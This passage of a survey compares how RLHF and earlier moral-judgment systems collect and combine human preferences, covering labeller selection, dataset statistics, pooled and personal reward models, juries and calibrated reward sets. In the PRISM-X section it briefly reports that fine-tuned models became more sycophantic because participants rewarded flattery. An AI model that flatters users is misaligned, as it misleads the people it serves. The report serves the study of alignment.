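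Ge and colleagues used the weaker form of separability for their alternative rules. It applies only when two datasets yield the same complete ranking, but leximax Copeland still violates it. Choosing the linear reward that agrees with the most individual votes satisfies this separability and PMC but violates Pareto efficiency. In an example with twenty responses and six voters, that rule ranks the second response above the first although all six voters prefer the first. Forbidding such reversals restores Pareto efficiency, but the rule then violates separability. A version of leximax that ranks responses by first-place votes satisfies separability and winner monotonicity.

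All these rules output only rankings, but RLHF also uses the sizes of the rewards. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) proposes definitions of separability and related axioms that take those sizes into account. For example, its version of Condorcet consistency can require the Condorcet winner to outscore the others by a set margin.

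## Which design choices language-model training kept and dropped

The axioms concern what a method does with comparisons once it has them. Developers also have to decide whom to ask, how often to ask them, whether to keep each person's answers separate, and when to combine them. RLHF differs from the moral-judgment systems more in these choices than in its mathematics.

### Who answers, and how many questions

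The Moral Machine accepted answers from any visitor to its website, the kidney study hired online workers to stand in for the public, and 412 Food Rescue asked 23 people involved in its donations. Language-model developers mostly hire labellers. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for details about these labellers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, just over half of them in South-East Asia, and selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' rankings. Anthropic hired American crowdworkers for its early data and did not screen them for agreement. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many people made them. Reports on later models contain very little information about labellers.

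Selecting people who agree with the researchers makes sense if the job is to apply a standard that the company has set, but it would be indefensible in a vote. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they, and through them the company, had chosen the objectives. Expertise is another reason to be selective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. For HelpSteer3, an open dataset from NVIDIA, annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Chalkidis notes that developers also rely increasingly on AI-generated comparisons and responses.

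The table compares four public datasets with two of the earlier systems. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from 21 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset collected in five countries. The averages for HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 are calculated from published totals.

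| | People | Comparisons per person | People judging the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 1.3 million | about 14 | from one to thousands |
| Kidney study | 289 | 28 | 289 |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 |
| HelpSteer3 | over 6,400 | roughly 19 to 32 (mean) | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

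Anthropic had only 115 labellers, but each answered about a hundred times as many questions as a typical Moral Machine visitor. Anthropic favoured its most prolific crowdworkers, who therefore have the most influence on a model trained on everyone's pooled answers. The food charity, by contrast, decided explicitly how much voting power each group should have.

When only one person judges each pair, the data cannot show whether anyone would have disagreed. HelpSteer3 has several judges per pair, but Wang and colleagues remove much of the disagreement before training. Labellers score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most, drop the pair if even those differ by more than 2, and round their average. If five labellers give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the average of all five is zero, a tie. The procedure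 keeps 2, 2 and 1 and records a 2, so the reward model learns that the second response is clearly better. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between labellers and attribute it partly to this filtering. They regard large disagreements as a sign that a task was too subjective or that someone missed something important.

The moral-judgment researchers also chose their alternatives to reveal what people cared about. The Moral Machine, for example, varied age, species and legality. RLHF usually compares whatever responses a language model produces, and these can be too alike to reveal differences in values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. The models' English responses matched the values of only 41% of the people. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none that favoured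 tradition, or none that favoured security over self-expression. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values produced much more variety than sampling from all 21 models, and the team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

### Records of who answered

Fitting a model to each person requires knowing which answers came from the same person. The public version of HH-RLHF does not show which of its 115 labellers gave each answer. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, so there are no people to identify. PRISM, Community Alignment and the volunteer-built OpenAssistant dataset do identify individuals.

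Published accounts conflict on whether votes can be linked to individual users on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the responses of two unnamed models. *PEARL* (2026) describes about 200,000 anonymous votes with no lasting user identifiers. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, sorted 33,000 of its conversations by user, and *EpiPersona* (2026) lists Arena and PRISM among the few public datasets with several records per person. The descriptions may refer to different releases. Companies presumably know whom they paid for which answers, so the lack of identifiers may reflect what they publish more than what they record.

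Annotator identities also help researchers check answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should establish that answers express preferences at all before combining them. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They could not have found this in pooled data without annotator identities.

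### Why developers pool

Most people answer too few questions to fit a separate model to each of them. The 33,000 Arena conversations came from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five comparisons, on topics where personal taste mattered and AI judges disagreed, which left 131 people with a median of seven comparisons. Even the Moral Machine's fourteen answers per person were too few to determine 23 weights, and a reward model for text can have billions of weights.

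The open-ended set of responses makes this worse. Each worker in the kidney study could compare all 28 pairs of patients, but nobody can read every possible answer to a prompt. A reward model has to learn what the text means and what makes an answer good, so it has to be trained on everyone's comparisons. Three existing methods for personal reward models predicted between 54% and 61% of the choices in Ryan and colleagues' data, where random guessing would get 50%. The food-rescue models had averaged 83%, but Ryan and colleagues had deliberately selected hard cases for their data.

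The best evidence for pooling comes from an experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated responses. The team had trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled preferences, and a second version that also learned ten input vectors for each person to represent their tastes. Participants talked to both versions without knowing which was which, as well as to the original model and one given a written description of them.

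| Model | Chosen after first response | Average rating compared with original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Participants rewarded sycophancy, and both fine-tuned models became more sycophantic, so giving each person their own model does not correct a bias that nearly everyone shares.

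The small gain from personal training may be partly due to the data, however. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models particular values using PRISM's prompts and responses, and an AI judge picked the response that better fitted each value. Fine-tuning on the original responses hardly changed the models. With deliberately varied responses to the same prompts, the fine-tuned models beat the models they started from in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. If PRISM's responses don't show how people differ, no method can learn much about individuals from them.

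Simulated users are a cheap substitute for more answers from real people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a 2025 paper on individual reward models, used GPT-4o to simulate 1,500 PRISM participants. Kirk and colleagues also tested simulated users, and found that they reproduced the overall order of the four models fairly well but predicted individuals poorly. Given a participant's own conversations, they identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own numerical ratings.

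Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that legitimate disagreement deserves to be preserved for its own sake, so the case against pooling does not depend on personal models being more accurate. They cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and simple error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest recording dissent alongside it, as courts do. They also ask developers to release each annotator's answers so that others can at least try combining them differently.

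### Juries and sets of reward models

Some researchers do model annotators individually and let the models vote. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning*, in which a classifier predicts how individual annotators would label something, and the classifier's designer decides which kinds of people sit on the jury. Papers on reward models still cite it, including *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

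*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea to a language model's responses. Everyone's comparisons together train a small set of shared reward functions, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of them. A new juror therefore has only a few weights to estimate, which takes few answers. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because jurors submit rankings, people with large weights gain no extra influence, whereas they did when the Moral Machine system averaged weights.

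Freedman tested this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using six moral dimensions and weights that she set by hand. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true models. The test was favourable because the simulated people valued exactly the features that the models used. She then ran juries of 30 on three questions under four voting rules. When all jurors came from one century, the rules agreed on a response in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, they agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule usually chose a different response from plurality and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of a response does not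 change the result, and language models often produce near-copies.

Ordinary RLHF settles conflicts between people during training and does not hold another vote for each new prompt. Freedman's jury votes on every prompt, as the food-rescue models do. This requires generating and scoring several responses each time, but developers can inspect the votes and replace jurors as values change without retraining the language model. If a population's values move by at most δ per recruitment round, a jury drawn equally from the last five rounds is out of date by at most 2δ, apart from sampling and estimation errors.

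*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with several weighted reward models, without needing to know who the annotators are. The set of models is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of the total weight on models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer a to b, then models with 60% of the weight should too. The method trains one model on the annotators' vote shares, trains each subsequent model on the remaining error, and adjusts the weights after each step.

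A single reward model that always predicts the majority's choice treats a 60–40 split as 100–0, which gives a squared error of 0.16. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models often had a lower average error than the best possible single model of this kind. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, but a language model trained only to maximise its reward would still favour the majority's response. With a calibrated set, developers train a separate language model on each reward. They can then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the set's weights.

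Halpern and colleagues' method needs several judges per pair of responses, which the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets lack. Its reward models need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations would produce the same vote shares on each pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to match those shares, and concede that this does not guarantee the right share of people choosing each response first when there are three or more.

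### Influence and resemblance

RLHF and the kidney study both use the Bradley–Terry model, but this doesn't show that one borrowed from the other. Google's report on its Gemma models cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 article directly. Chalkidis traces RLHF to reinforcement-learning research from 2017, the year the Moral Machine system appeared, so the two probably developed in parallel.

Ge and colleagues state that their later theoretical work on reward models "builds on" the 2020 study of axioms, and they reuse its requirements about unanimous preferences and majorities. Ariel Procaccia co-wrote both papers, along with the Moral Machine work, the food-rescue work and the paper on calibrated rewards.

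The axiomatic work also had some documented influence on data collection. For part of the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each prompt, partly to support voting-based methods. They cite Ge and colleagues for these methods and thank Procaccia for feedback. They describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with such overlap, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several annotators per pair.

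Noothigattu and colleagues credited the idea of models voting on people's behalf to an earlier position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues. In 2024, Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and others argued in another position paper that social choice should guide AI alignment. Freedman cites the 2024 paper and Ge and colleagues for her jury's voting stage. Her new paper also cites the kidney study, which she led, and the food-rescue project, but as examples of AI in public decisions, not as sources for her design.

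Freedman's shared reward functions resemble the 2018 model by Kim and colleagues, which used other people's answers to improve estimates of each person's moral weights. She attributes the technique to recent work on personalised reward models, so it is unclear whether the 2018 model influenced her work.
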